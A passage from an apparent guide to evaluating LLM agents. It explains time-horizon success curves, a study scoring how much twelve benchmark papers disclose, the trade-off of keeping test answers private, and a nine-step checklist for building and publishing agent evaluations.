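where t is the human time for a task, h is the time at which the agent succeeds half of the time, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is eight hours and b is 1. The agent would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about five minutes. If the sales report takes an accountant 45 minutes, the curve predicts a success rate of about 91%, and only about a one in three chance of twelve correct reports in a row.

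A horizon of eight hours therefore doesn't mean that a company can leave the agent alone for a working day. The horizon also depends on whose times were used, since a new employee may need three times as long as someone who knows the template. Results on the company's own sales reports are better evidence than the curve, because a horizon measured on software tasks may not carry over to them. Two jobs that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

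### Publish enough for someone else to check

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on the same coding benchmark. The reports used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

They then scored twelve benchmark papers on five kinds of information: the exact benchmark and grader, the harness and environment, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. They marked each as absent (0), partial (0.5) or disclosed (1). The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer or coding tests averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers reported what the runs cost or identified the exact software image the agents worked in. A name and version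 tag doesn't identify an image exactly, because someone can later attach the same tag to different software.

The 0.38 is a rough figure. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and for two papers relied on the abstract and the project's web page. Some decisions were debatable. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got 0 for its harness because it tested models without one, but another auditor might have left that item out. The score also measures only disclosure, so a badly designed test could get full marks.

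If everything is published, future models may train on the answers. According to PyTorchKR, 60% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index now relies on private tests or withheld answers, and Google DeepMind has piloted a method that hides a test's questions from the model's owner and the model's weights from the tester. Ghosh's guide recommends protecting the questions if necessary but publishing the harness, the grading method and the reasons for the task design. The company could release five practice reports with full records and keep the scored ones private.

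### What to decide, test and publish

1. Decide what claim the result should support, including the success rate and the kinds of task it covers.
2. Write the tasks with people who do the work, and have two of them solve each one independently.
3. Fix the environment, permissions and budget, and list the changes that the agent may make.
4. Choose a grader for each requirement, using code wherever the final state or the log contains the answer.
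5. Run the reference solution, the agent that does nothing, an unusual valid route and several known failures through the graders.
6. Have people do the tasks under the same conditions.
7. Set the number of tasks and repeats, and the rules for discarding runs, before testing the agent.
8. Read the records of failures and of a random sample of passes.
9. Publish the average success rate and pass^k with their uncertainty, along with the side effects, costs, failure types, grader error rates, and exact versions of the model, harness, environment and graders.
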